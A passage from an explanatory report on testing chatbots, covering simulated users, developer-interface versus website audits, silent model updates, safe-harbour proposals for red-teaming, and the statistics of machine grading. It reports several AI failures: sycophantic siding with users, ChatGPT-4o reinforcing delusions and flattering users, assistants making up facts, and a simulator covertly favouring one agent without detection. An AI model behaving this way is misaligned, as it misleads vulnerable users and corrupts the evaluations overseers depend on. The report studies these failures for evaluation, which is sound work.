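Simulated users are agreeable, so they might also give high ratings. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations that human participants had rated. It scored the agent higher than people did for seeming human, by 55% of the width of the scale, and higher overall, by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people on whether the agent had completed the task.

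A company can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every rating, because the error can go the other way. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus and then gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a persona based on each of them. On average, people rated their satisfaction with the chosen product 4.5 out of 5, while the simulated shoppers rated theirs 3.97. Yet the simulated shoppers rarely reported frustration in their written comments. One of the human shoppers complained that Rufus had started by showing clothes for the wrong gender, and a complaint like that is much more useful to a developer than either average.

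People also disagreed with τ-bench's fixed checks. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the checks, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Customers can't see the database, so they may not notice that the agent has exchanged the wrong item. The checks can also reject a reasonable solution that the test's designers did not foresee. A high pass rate is therefore weak evidence that customers were satisfied, whether they were simulated or played by people.

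Stronger models were not reliably better at playing customers. OpenAI's models tended to improve, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7, and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 66.0. Four models trained specifically to play users or characters scored between 46.9 and 67.2. GPT-5.6-Sol's poor results in the study by Gul and colleagues suggest that the problem persists in newer models.

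A high similarity score doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. GPT-5.1 had an overall similarity score of 73.5 but a calibration error of 17.2 points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 but predicted the agent's success as well as people did. A tester who wants to estimate a success rate should choose a simulator by its calibration error, because the overall score also includes habits that may have little effect on the result.

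Zhou and colleagues also tried to fix the behaviour by instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and object to mistakes. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for humans. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for humans. The overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. This was one prompt for one model, so other instructions might work better. But a tester who changes the instructions has to compare the simulator with people again.

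### Advice that the user has to act on

In τ-bench, the agent carries out the task itself. A chatbot that gives advice depends much more on its user, who has to describe the problem, understand the answer and decide what to do.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Doctors wrote ten cases, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants imagined having the symptoms, named the conditions that might be relevant, and chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups each consulted a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

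Bean and colleagues also gave the cases directly to the models and later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. They adapted the simulated patient's instructions from CRAFT-MD, the medical test mentioned earlier.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models, given the full case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
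| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who used the models were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming relevant conditions. A test with simulated patients would have made the models look much more helpful than they were.

The transcripts suggest two reasons: people lost information when they described the case and again when they read the advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information, and in nine of those the person never supplied more. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but fewer than 35% of participants' final answers included one. A simulated patient has the whole case in its instructions and can easily copy a condition from the reply into its answer.

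Simulated patients also varied too little. Bean and colleagues ran ten conversations for each combination of case and model. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated patients chose the right level of care in all ten conversations or in none. The repeats therefore added little information and didn't show how much results would vary between people.

The simulated patients did not even reliably predict which cases people would find difficult. Their success at naming conditions had no clear relationship with people's success on the same cases. For choosing the level of care, people's success rate was, on average, only 20 to 33 percentage points higher on a case the simulated patients always got right than on one they always got wrong. With ten cases per model, these estimates are very uncertain, and the true relationship could be considerably stronger.

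The participants took part between August and October 2024, so the models are now more than two years old. These percentages can't predict how people would do with a current assistant, or how well a current model would play the patient. But better medical knowledge alone would not have solved the problem, because the models already identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full case. A newer model would have to get more information from people and explain its advice more clearly, and only a test with people can confirm that it does.

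The shopping study shows that agreement on a simple outcome can be misleading. The simulated twins matched people on whether to buy anything with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect, but a high score was almost inevitable because all the people bought something and the twins did so in 76 of 80 sessions. A twin chose the same product as its human counterpart in only 1.3% of cases. This doesn't necessarily make the twins poor substitutes, because two similar people might also choose different products, as might one person on different days. Sun and colleagues did not measure either possibility, and they recommend treating the twins' evaluations only as "directional signals".

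### Can simulated users at least rank products?

A company choosing between two versions of a chatbot may not need to know the exact success rate of either. If using simulated customers raises both measured rates by ten percentage points, the better version still scores higher.

This defence fails when the error differs between products. Suppose version A succeeds 80% of the time with simulated customers and version B 78%. Real customers leave out more details, and B is better at asking for them, so A succeeds 60% of the time with real customers and B 68%. A company relying on the simulation would choose A, the worse version, and running more simulated conversations would only make it more confident in that choice.

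Neither τ-bench study tests the defence, because in each of them people talked to only one agent. The available evidence on rankings comes mostly from search systems. It often uses Kendall's tau, which has no connection with τ-bench:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

*AutoSim* (2026) compared a simulator's ranking of twelve conversational search systems with an official ranking from NIST, the US standards institute. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Tau was 0.66, which means that about 55 of the 66 pairs of systems were in the same order in both rankings. The 95% confidence interval for tau was wide, from 0.30 to 0.90.

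The result was less reliable for systems of similar quality. Among the six closest systems from 2023, tau was 0.33, with 10 of the 15 pairs in the right order. Among the six closest from 2024, it was 0.87, with 14 of the 15 in the right order. Comparisons between similar systems matter most to a company deciding whether to release an update, because two versions of the same product are often close in quality.

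*SimEval-IR* (2026) reports a tau of at least 0.77 on each of four datasets for every simulator that considered the relevance of search results. But both *SimEval-IR* and *AutoSim* used reference rankings based on judgements of which results were relevant to a query, not on how well live users did. In *AutoSim*, the agreement came from the model's ability to judge relevance, while its persona contributed realistic behaviour. In *SimEval-IR*, measures of realism correlated at most moderately with ranking accuracy across two pooled datasets. These simulators may rank search systems well because they are good at judging search results, which doesn't tell us whether they could rank chatbots that have to cope with vague or impatient users.

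*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared six simulators using 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents to build things such as apps and games. The simulator that best reproduced a reference ranking of the agents was not the one that behaved most like the real users. When the researchers told a simulator to favour one agent, that agent's position in the ranking changed, and none of four existing sets of quality checks detected the favouritism. Simulators in normal use get no such instruction, but language models sometimes prefer their own output when grading, so it seems unwise to let a model simulate the customer in a comparison that includes a product built on the same model.

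Training may improve the simulators' ratings that some rankings depend on. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that trained simulators agreed better with people's ratings than simulators that had only been given instructions. The human ratings came from the conversations about mathematics and writing that Dou and colleagues collected. However, a simulator can predict ratings of individual conversations fairly well and still rank two similar products in the wrong order.

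The τ-bench team led by Xuhui Zhou recommends comparing many agents with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This is sensible, but the human check costs more when two products perform similarly, which is also when it is most needed. A company needs about 90 human conversations per product to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level. At the $5.33 per conversation that Dou and colleagues paid, that costs just under $1,000 in total. Detecting a difference between 64% and 70% takes about 960 conversations per product and costs more than $10,000 in total. A company that can't afford this should treat the two products as tied.

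### Finding faults without imitating people perfectly

Simulated users are most useful for finding faults, because a real failure matters even if the simulator poorly predicts how often it happens. A person can read the transcript and judge whether a customer could plausibly have written those messages.

That check is necessary because the simulated user may have caused the failure. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The customer alone caused 40.0% of the simulated failures, and the agent alone caused 48.9%. With people, the shares were 62.2% and 24.5%. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would probably spend too much time improving how the agent carries out clear requests, and too little on helping customers who misunderstand a question or forget part of what they wanted.

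Simulated users can also miss faults. Wang and colleagues found that assistants made up information more often in conversations with people than in simulated ones. The method could explain part of the difference, since participants flagged errors in their own conversations while other people checked the simulated ones, and the assistants were not always the same. But the researchers also noticed that people asked for details the assistants didn't have, such as an exact weather forecast or the web address of a course, and the assistants made them up. A tester can add such requests to the simulated user's instructions, but only after learning from real conversations that people make them.

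## Does testing through the developer interface test the product?

We learn little about a product from a test whose messages never reach it, however closely the simulated user resembles a real customer. Most automated tests go through the developer interface. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that people talk to chatbots through apps and websites, which researchers almost never use for testing.

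The developer interface is much easier to automate. A program can send text and get text back without finding buttons on a page, and it can send many requests at once. Testers can also set the model's instructions and temperature themselves, which makes a test easier to repeat. But these tests usually leave out the layers that the company adds for ordinary users, such as search and filters.

Leaving out these layers can distort the results in either direction. If a filter blocks harmless requests, a tester using the developer interface will miss the fault. If web search corrects an outdated answer before the user sees it, the same tester will report a fault that users never see.

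### The same questions by two routes

The 3.4-point gap in accuracy mentioned earlier comes from an audit at Stanford University by Wang, Baumann and colleagues. They tested seven systems (two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini) by sending identical questions through the developer interface and through the product itself. Six of the nine tests covered general abilities such as school mathematics and science, and the other three covered social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For each question, software waited until every session was ready and then submitted it by both routes within seconds, so a product update was unlikely to affect only one side. The researchers ran every test five times between March and May 2026.

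The 95% confidence interval for the average gap is 1.2 to 5.6 points. The websites were also less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time on the websites and 96.9% of the time through the developer interface. The table lists the developer interface's lead for each system, in percentage points.

| System | Lead in accuracy | Lead in consistency |
|---|---|---|
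| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 1.6 |

A small drop in accuracy can be a large relative increase in errors. On school mathematics, the systems averaged 98.7% accuracy through the developer interface and 97.0% on the websites, so the share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 1.3% to 3.0%.

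The largest gap by far was in sycophancy. This test used posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. It paired each post where readers had sided with the writer with a version that reversed the perspective, so that the writer was now at fault. A model that sides with the writer both times is agreeing with whoever asks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this for 27% of the pairs through the developer interface and 56% on the website. Across all seven systems, the gap on this test averaged 12 points. Without this test, the overall average gap would fall from 3.4 points to about 2.4.

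Testers can't correct for the difference by subtracting three points from every result, because systems sometimes scored higher on the website. GPT-5.3 Instant did so in three of the nine tests. Which product scored higher could also depend on whether testers used the developer interface or the website. On the questions about social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant by 92.8% to 91.5% through the developer interface, but lost by 90.8% to 93.9% on the website. The developer interface and website rankings agreed least on tests where all the systems had similar scores.

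Wang and colleagues make a misleading comparison when they say that switching routes can reduce accuracy as much as going back a full model version. Their figure for a version change, 4.5 points, is the average size of the score differences between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 (with reasoning turned off), ignoring which model scored higher. But the newer model scored lower on eight of the nine tests and 1.3 points lower on average, so going back to the older one would mostly have improved accuracy.

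Wang and colleagues tried to close the gap by adding publicly circulating versions of the companies' hidden instructions, though these may be incomplete or out of date. This reduced consistency to roughly the websites' level, but the average size of the accuracy gap, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points for the five systems they tried. In some cases the gap grew much wider. GPT-5.3 Instant answered 88% of one set of common-sense questions correctly through the developer interface and 91% on the website, but only 63% through the developer interface with the instructions added.

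Changing the temperature and a related setting made no significant difference, and changing how much the models could reason mattered in only one of eight comparisons. But the researchers tried these settings on just two of the nine tests, and the sycophancy test wasn't one of them.

The cause of the gap is also unclear, because companies generally don't reveal which version of a model their websites use. Wang and colleagues matched each product with the closest model available to developers. If a website was running a different version, part of the gap comes from the difference between models rather than from the added layers. The cause matters to anyone trying to reproduce the product through the developer interface, but less to someone who only wants to know how well the product works, since the developer interface gives them the wrong figure either way.

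The researchers switched off memory and, where they could, web search, to make the two routes comparable. The 3.4-point difference they found therefore doesn't measure what an ordinary user would notice with those features on. Search, for example, would probably help a chatbot answer questions about recent events, and could put the website ahead of the developer interface. Every question was a single message, so the audit could not find differences that develop over a conversation.

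### Conversations of twenty turns

Kirgis and colleagues, at Princeton University, tested whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions and conspiracy theories over 20 turns. They wrote 14 opening messages, including one from a user who had slept for two hours and believed the building's lifts were stopping at whichever floor came to mind. Kimi K2, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, played a trusting user who was willing to be led into delusional thinking. The researchers ran every opening with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both the developer interface and the ChatGPT website, which made 56 conversations. Research assistants copied the messages back and forth by hand for the 28 conversations on the website.

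Two assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviours (reinforcing a delusion, escalating, flattering the user and giving harmful advice) and four helpful ones (pushing back, calming the user, changing the subject and suggesting outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table gives the average total per reply.

| | Harmful behaviours | Helpful behaviours |
|---|---|---|
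| ChatGPT-4o, developer interface | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT-4o, website | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| ChatGPT-5, developer interface | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| ChatGPT-5, website | 2.26 | 3.22 |

The developer interface made ChatGPT-4o look much worse than the product and ChatGPT-5 look somewhat better. It therefore exaggerated the improvement between the two models, with harmful behaviours falling by 85% through the developer interface and by 69% on the website. The largest difference was in suggestions of outside help, which scored about 40 times higher for ChatGPT-4o on the website.

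The result for ChatGPT-5 is much less certain. With only 14 conversations by each route, the difference in harmful behaviours could easily be due to chance, and the difference in helpful ones may be too. The assistants also agreed only moderately with each other, with a correlation between their ratings of 0.41 for individual behaviours and 0.52 for the harmful and helpful totals. The correlation was highest for suggestions of outside help, at 0.68, and only 0.09 for harmful advice. But the main results were the same whichever grader the researchers used, including a language model, so disagreement between graders probably doesn't explain the gap for ChatGPT-4o.

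ChatGPT-4o may have behaved more like ChatGPT-5 on the website partly because OpenAI routed some conversations to other models. OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a model that reasons before answering, and Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that the developer interface did the same. They could not confirm this explanation because they could not see which model had written each reply.

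The gap for ChatGPT-4o also shrank as the conversations went on. At first, the model reinforced delusions and escalated more through the developer interface than on the website, but after about 15 turns the two were similar. On the website, it suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often later. A five-turn test would therefore have exaggerated the difference and missed the later drop in these suggestions on the website.

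Both models are well over a year old, so the scores are weak evidence about today's ChatGPT. But they show that the error from testing through the developer interface can be large and in the opposite direction to the one in the Stanford audit.

### Updates that nobody announces

Kirgis and colleagues ran their developer-interface tests in early October 2025 and compared the results with those from SpiralBench, the public test they had adapted. SpiralBench had used the same 14 openings in mid-August. ChatGPT-5's harmful behaviours outweighed its helpful ones by about ten to one in August, but the helpful ones outweighed the harmful ones by a wide margin in October. A language model graded both sets of conversations, and the endpoint (the address to which the program sent its messages) had the same name both times.

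Different teams ran the two tests, so differences in procedure may have contributed. But ChatGPT-4o's results hardly changed over the same two months, which makes procedure less likely to be the main reason. OpenAI's documentation also implies that the model behind the ChatGPT-5 endpoint will change, because the endpoint always points to the version ChatGPT currently uses. This keeps the endpoint closer to the product, but its name alone doesn't identify which model produced a result.

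A change may also be brief. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a week because it had made the model too flattering. Test results from that week would soon have been out of date, but testing only before or after it would have missed a fault that reached a huge number of users.

Testers can't prevent updates, but they can record the time of every conversation and repeat a small, fixed set of questions throughout the test. If the answers to those questions shift by more than their usual variation, the product has probably changed, and testers should report the results from before and after the change separately.

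### A dispute over election answers

Companies sometimes reject unfavourable results because the testers used the developer interface. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a January 2024 test in which election officials and AI experts rated five models' answers to 26 questions that voters might ask. A majority of the raters judged 51% of the answers inaccurate. Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would use its Meta AI product, not the bare Llama 2 model. It said Meta AI had responded to most of the same questions by directing users to official sources. Anthropic said its pop-up with voting information did not appear in the developer interface, but it had announced the pop-up only after the test. Proof News acknowledged that websites might give different answers, but said developers build many apps on these interfaces, so voters may use the bare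 models without knowing it.

Suppose a tester finds that a third of a chatbot's answers about voting are wrong, and the company objects that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The tester can weaken this kind of objection by repeating some of the questions on the website and getting comparable results.

The company's objection is plausible in principle, because a chatbot needs current information to answer such questions. When Anthropic put more than 600 questions about the 2026 US midterm elections to two of its models, they used web search 92% and 95% of the time. In mid-October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would add official voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works to Claude, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). A model without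 search or official data has to rely on its training data, which won't include recent changes such as a polling place that moved last month.

If the tester is right, however, missing safeguards can't account for most of the errors, because the errors also occurred on the website. How strong this reply is depends on how many answers the tester collected there. With 50 answers, a third of them wrong, the true error rate could be from about 20% to nearly 50%. If the company added new voting information partway through the test, the answers would also come from more than one version of the product.

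Even a test result from a few weeks before an election may be out of date by Election Day, when it matters most. Anthropic reports that elections and voting made up about 0.51% of US conversations in its consumer app during one week before the vote (*Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, 2026) and more than 5% on Election Day (*Looking back on the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

Testers can avoid most of this argument by reporting results from the developer interface and the product separately, with the number of answers from each, or by testing only the product voters use.

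### Automating the website

A company can connect its test software directly to its complete product, but outsiders have to use the website as a customer would. Wang and colleagues created eleven new accounts and logged in by hand. Their software used new browser profiles for each run so that cookies from earlier runs could not affect the answers. Before every question, it opened a new chat and selected the model again. It avoided pasting the questions because one website turned long pasted text into an attachment. The software checked the page twice a second until the reply was complete, and a separate program removed buttons, citations and other parts of the page before scoring.

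A redesign of the page can break such software, and websites try to detect and block automated visitors. To reduce the risk of being blocked and respect the companies' limits, the researchers sent at most 150 questions every three hours and paused for two hours after any notice from a website to slow down.

At that pace, even a modest test takes days. The six tests of general ability contain 858 questions, so five runs require 4,290 answers from each product. In a single queue, this takes

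4,290 / 150 × 3 hours ≈ 86 hours

or about three and a half days. The 858 questions are themselves a selection from 28,659, and five runs of the full collection would take about four months.

Testing whole conversations takes even longer. Ten thousand conversations with five user messages each would occupy one queue for 1,000 hours, or nearly six weeks. Several accounts can work in parallel if the company allows it, but a tester who wants to show that a failure is very rare can no longer count on collecting a large sample quickly. The company is also more likely to update the product during a slow test. The Stanford researchers took eleven weeks to collect their answers.

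Fresh sessions make a test easier to repeat, but they exclude the memory a chatbot may keep of a regular user's earlier chats. Kirgis and colleagues also used temporary chats, and suspect that memory could make a chatbot more likely to reinforce delusions. Neither audit covers people who return every day to a chatbot that has this memory.

### Repeating a sample on the website

A tester can run most conversations through the developer interface and repeat a random sample of *n* scenarios on the website. Let *aᵢ* be 1 if scenario *i* fails through the developer interface and 0 if it passes, and let *cᵢ* be the same for the website. Then

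estimated product failure rate = failure rate in all developer-interface tests + (1/*n*) × Σ (*cᵢ* − *aᵢ*)

Suppose that 5% of 10,000 scenarios fail through the developer interface and that the tester repeats 500 of the 10,000 on the website. Of those 500, 15 fail both ways, 30 fail only on the website and 10 fail only through the developer interface. The correction is (30 − 10)/500, or 4 percentage points, so the estimated failure rate on the website is 9%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

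In this example, the 10,000 tests through the developer interface add little to the estimate. The 500 website tests, 45 of which failed, would have given the same 9% failure rate on their own, with almost the same margin of error. The larger set improves the estimate substantially only if the same scenarios tend to fail by both routes, and here two-thirds of the website failures did not occur through the developer interface.

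The developer interface is more useful for finding faults. A tester can search thousands of scenarios there, then repeat only the failures on the website to confirm that users can encounter them. Some tests should still start on the website, because faults in the layers it adds, such as an overcautious filter, appear only there.

### Permission to test

Outside testers may also be breaking a company's rules. Wang and colleagues warn that terms of service may restrict browser automation even for research. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, says in a policy brief that leading companies' terms prohibit outside research on safety and trustworthiness, so researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action.

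In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test AI systems in good faith. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* asks companies for two voluntary commitments. One would give legal protection to researchers who follow established practices for disclosing security flaws. The other would protect their accounts from termination, because a promise not to sue doesn't stop a company from suspending an account or limiting its messages.

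Later proposals build on this idea. According to the Knight Institute, the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* calls for protection for researchers and a common system for reporting flaws and coordinating work on them. In 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, introduced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. CyberScoop reports that it gives companies a framework for offering AI researchers the kind of protection that security researchers already have. The framework covers AI safety and unintended behaviour that can affect security. It is less clear whether it would protect someone who automates a chatbot's website to count how often the chatbot gives the wrong polling place.

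Kirgis and colleagues ask companies for a developer interface that reproduces the consumer product as closely as possible. This would do more to make large tests practical than protection from lawsuits and suspensions, which would not by itself let testers send more than 150 questions every three hours. Outsiders would still have to check a sample on the website, because OpenAI had already presented the endpoints used in the Princeton audit as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT.

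## Can a machine grade the conversations?

Nobody reads every test conversation when there are thousands of them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, a study of voice assistants by Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), a full day's work covered 10 to 15 conversations. At that pace, one person would need more than 660 working days for 10,000. Ordinary reading would be faster, because the annotators in that study traced every speech-recognition error, but Harvard Medical School still estimated 650 hours for 10,000 conversations. A tester who automates the conversations therefore has to automate most of the grading too, or leave most conversations ungraded.

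In *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model graded 32,555 conversations between chatbots and simulated teenagers on 22 safety criteria. Clinicians wrote the scenarios and helped refine the criteria over 11 rounds, but the researchers calibrated the grader on only 30 conversations.

Machine grading is cheap. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation*, Huang, Chew and colleagues (2025) had 20 configurations of OpenAI models score the same 100 software test scripts five times each, estimating what percentage of a feature's requirements each script covered. A thousand scores cost between $0.45 and $78.96. These prices are only a rough guide for grading chats, because a long conversation would cost more to grade.

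More expensive configurations weren't reliably more accurate. GPT-4o Mini, at $1.01 per thousand, differed from the experts' scores by an average of 6.07 points out of 100, while GPT-5 with the most reasoning, at $78.96, differed by 6.16. The cheapest configuration was off by 16.83. Extra reasoning made GPT-5 more accurate but made the smallest GPT-5 model much less accurate. Depending on the configuration, the first attempt returned a usable score between 85.4% and 100% of the time, and testers have to pay to repeat failed attempts.

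### Errors that average out and errors that don't

A grader may score the same transcript differently on a second reading, which is random error. It may also make the same mistake every time, which is bias. If each score is off by a fixed bias *b* plus random error with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of the average over *n* conversations is

*b*² + σ²/*n*

Suppose a grader is 4 points too harsh on a 100-point scale and its random error has a standard deviation of 20. Over 100 conversations, the random error in the average score is typically about 2 points. Over 10,000, it falls to about 0.2, but the average is still 4 points too low.

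Grading the same transcripts again doesn't reveal bias either. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the small model Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of 17 graders on one set of paired answers. But swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of the pairs, and on 37% in a harder set. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), graders agreed with themselves 86% of the time but with other graders only 76% of the time, so the choice of grader can affect the verdict more than random variation does.

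Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score student essays at least three times each. On one set of essays, the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, although all 12 models' scores correlated about equally well with human scores. Averaging repeated scores made them more stable but not more accurate. Replacing a model with a newer version shifted scores by up to 133 points. A company that updated its grader between two chatbot releases could easily mistake such a shift for a change in the chatbot. In the study, rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of five version shifts, and testers could do the same with chatbot transcripts.

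Bias does less harm when a tester only wants to rank products and the grader is equally harsh on all of them. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long dialogues, three graders ranked the models almost identically, but one model's score varied by 8.7 points depending on the grader. So a product that must reach a fixed pass mark could pass with one grader and fail with another.

### When failures are rare

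Suppose 1% of 10,000 conversations are real failures. A grader catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the good conversations (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good conversations | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The grader flags 585 of the 10,000 conversations, but only 90 of those are real failures. The apparent failure rate is 5.85%, almost six times the true rate. Grading a million conversations would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

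Even random mistakes inflate this rate, because there are 99 good conversations the grader could wrongly flag for every bad one it could miss. Grading each conversation three times and taking the majority verdict would reduce false alarms from 5% of good conversations to 0.7% if the errors were random, but it wouldn't help if the grader wrongly flagged the same 495 conversations every time.

Reducing false alarms matters more here than catching the last few failures. A grader that caught all 100 failures would flag 595 conversations, while one that cleared 99% of the good ones would flag 189. At the invented price of $5 per transcript used earlier, avoiding 396 false alarms would save $1,980 in reading costs. Grading all 10,000 conversations at the highest price in Huang and colleagues' study would cost about $785 more than at the lowest.

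Pinterest uses a language model every day to estimate how often users see posts that break its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of views go to such posts and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the apparent violations are false. They therefore adjust the model's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms, and when the measured rate suddenly rises, experts check the most influential cases before the team accepts the change. Machine labelling still cut their costs more than tenfold.

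The same grader would give a nearly correct rate if failures were common. Mock and colleagues report that chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria when they hadn't been told the user was a teenager. If that were the true rate, the grader would report 41.8%.

Machine grading also helps find rare faults. A person who reads the 585 flagged conversations will see 90 failures, compared with about six in 585 conversations picked at random.

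### Correcting the rate

The apparent rate combines the failures the grader catches with the good conversations it wrongly flags:

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085/0.85, or 1%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for machine graders.

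The formula uses the grader's sensitivity and specificity, which testers can learn only by having people label some conversations. When failures are rare, small errors in these figures can change the corrected rate greatly. If the tester believed the specificity was 96% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would be 2.2%. At 94% it would be negative, which is impossible. Estimating the specificity to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 labelled good conversations.

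Sensitivity is harder to estimate because it requires examples of real failures. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a study in which researchers aimed to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each set of tests. They still struggled to find the 100 confirmed problems they wanted, and their estimates of sensitivity were very uncertain.

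A tester with the 10,000 conversations could read all 585 flagged ones and a random sample of 500 from the rest. The sample would have a 58% chance of containing none of the ten missed failures. If it contained none, the tester could conclude by the 3/*n* rule that the cleared conversations contain at most about 56 failures. Adding the 90 confirmed failures gives a failure rate between 0.9% and about 1.5% for the whole set, which is much more useful than the 5.85% that were flagged.

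A grader's error rates on one chatbot may not hold for another, so reusing them can give misleading results. Suppose chatbot A fails in 5% of conversations and chatbot B in 4%. The grader catches 90% of failures for both, but B's style leads it to wrongly flag 10% of B's good conversations, compared with 5% of A's. Correcting both results with A's error rates gives the right failure rate of 5% for A but 9.6% for B, so B appears to fail almost twice as often as A when it actually fails less.

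In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a similar problem with real models answering biology questions. One grader's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model's answers but only 1.09 for the other's, where 1 is no better than chance. When a grader's accuracy differs like this, applying the same correction to both models can favor the wrong one with high statistical confidence. Testers who compare products should therefore collect human labels for each one.

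### Combining a small human sample with many machine grades

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. People grade a random sample of conversations, the machine grades the same sample and a much larger set, and the tester calculates

estimated failure rate = *h* + λ(*g*_all − *g*_sample)

Here *h* is the failure rate in the sample according to people, *g*_sample is the rate in the same sample according to the machine, and *g*_all is the machine's rate in the larger set. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the machine's grades affect the estimate. With λ = 1, the correction is the same as the one for repeating a sample of tests on the website.

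Suppose human graders fail 30% of 500 conversations, and the machine fails 31% of the same 500 but 33% of another 10,000. The sample probably contains slightly too few failures, so the estimate with λ = 1 is 30% + (33% − 31%) = 32%. If the machine and the people disagreed on 35 of the 500, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 4 points for the human grades alone. Without the machine, people would have to grade about 1,300 conversations to get the same precision.

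The weight, λ, matters when failures are rare. In the earlier example, the grader disagrees with people on 5% of conversations, although only 1% are failures. With λ = 1, the grader's mistakes would make the estimate's variance about five times that of the human sample alone. The best weight is about 0.15.

Weighting the machine's grades by an amount estimated from the data does no worse than ignoring them, provided the sample is large enough. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns that it can do worse with very few labels, and the software the paper describes requires at least 15. That minimum is low for rare failures, since 15 random conversations have only a 14% chance of including a failure that occurs in 1% of conversations.

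### Why the saving is often less than twofold

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit on how many human labels a machine grader can save. Their main result covers yes-or-no verdicts, where people label a random sample and their verdicts count as the truth. It applies when the machine agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the chatbot being tested passes. Under those conditions, the machine's grades can at most halve the number of human labels needed for the same precision, however many conversations it grades. This holds for any unbiased method that uses only those labels and grades.

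The proof has two steps. More machine grades make *g*_all more precise, but they can't remove the uncertainty about how human and machine verdicts differ, which comes from the human sample. The best possible method therefore makes each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between human and machine verdicts. The next step shows that under the stated conditions, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the factor is at most 2.

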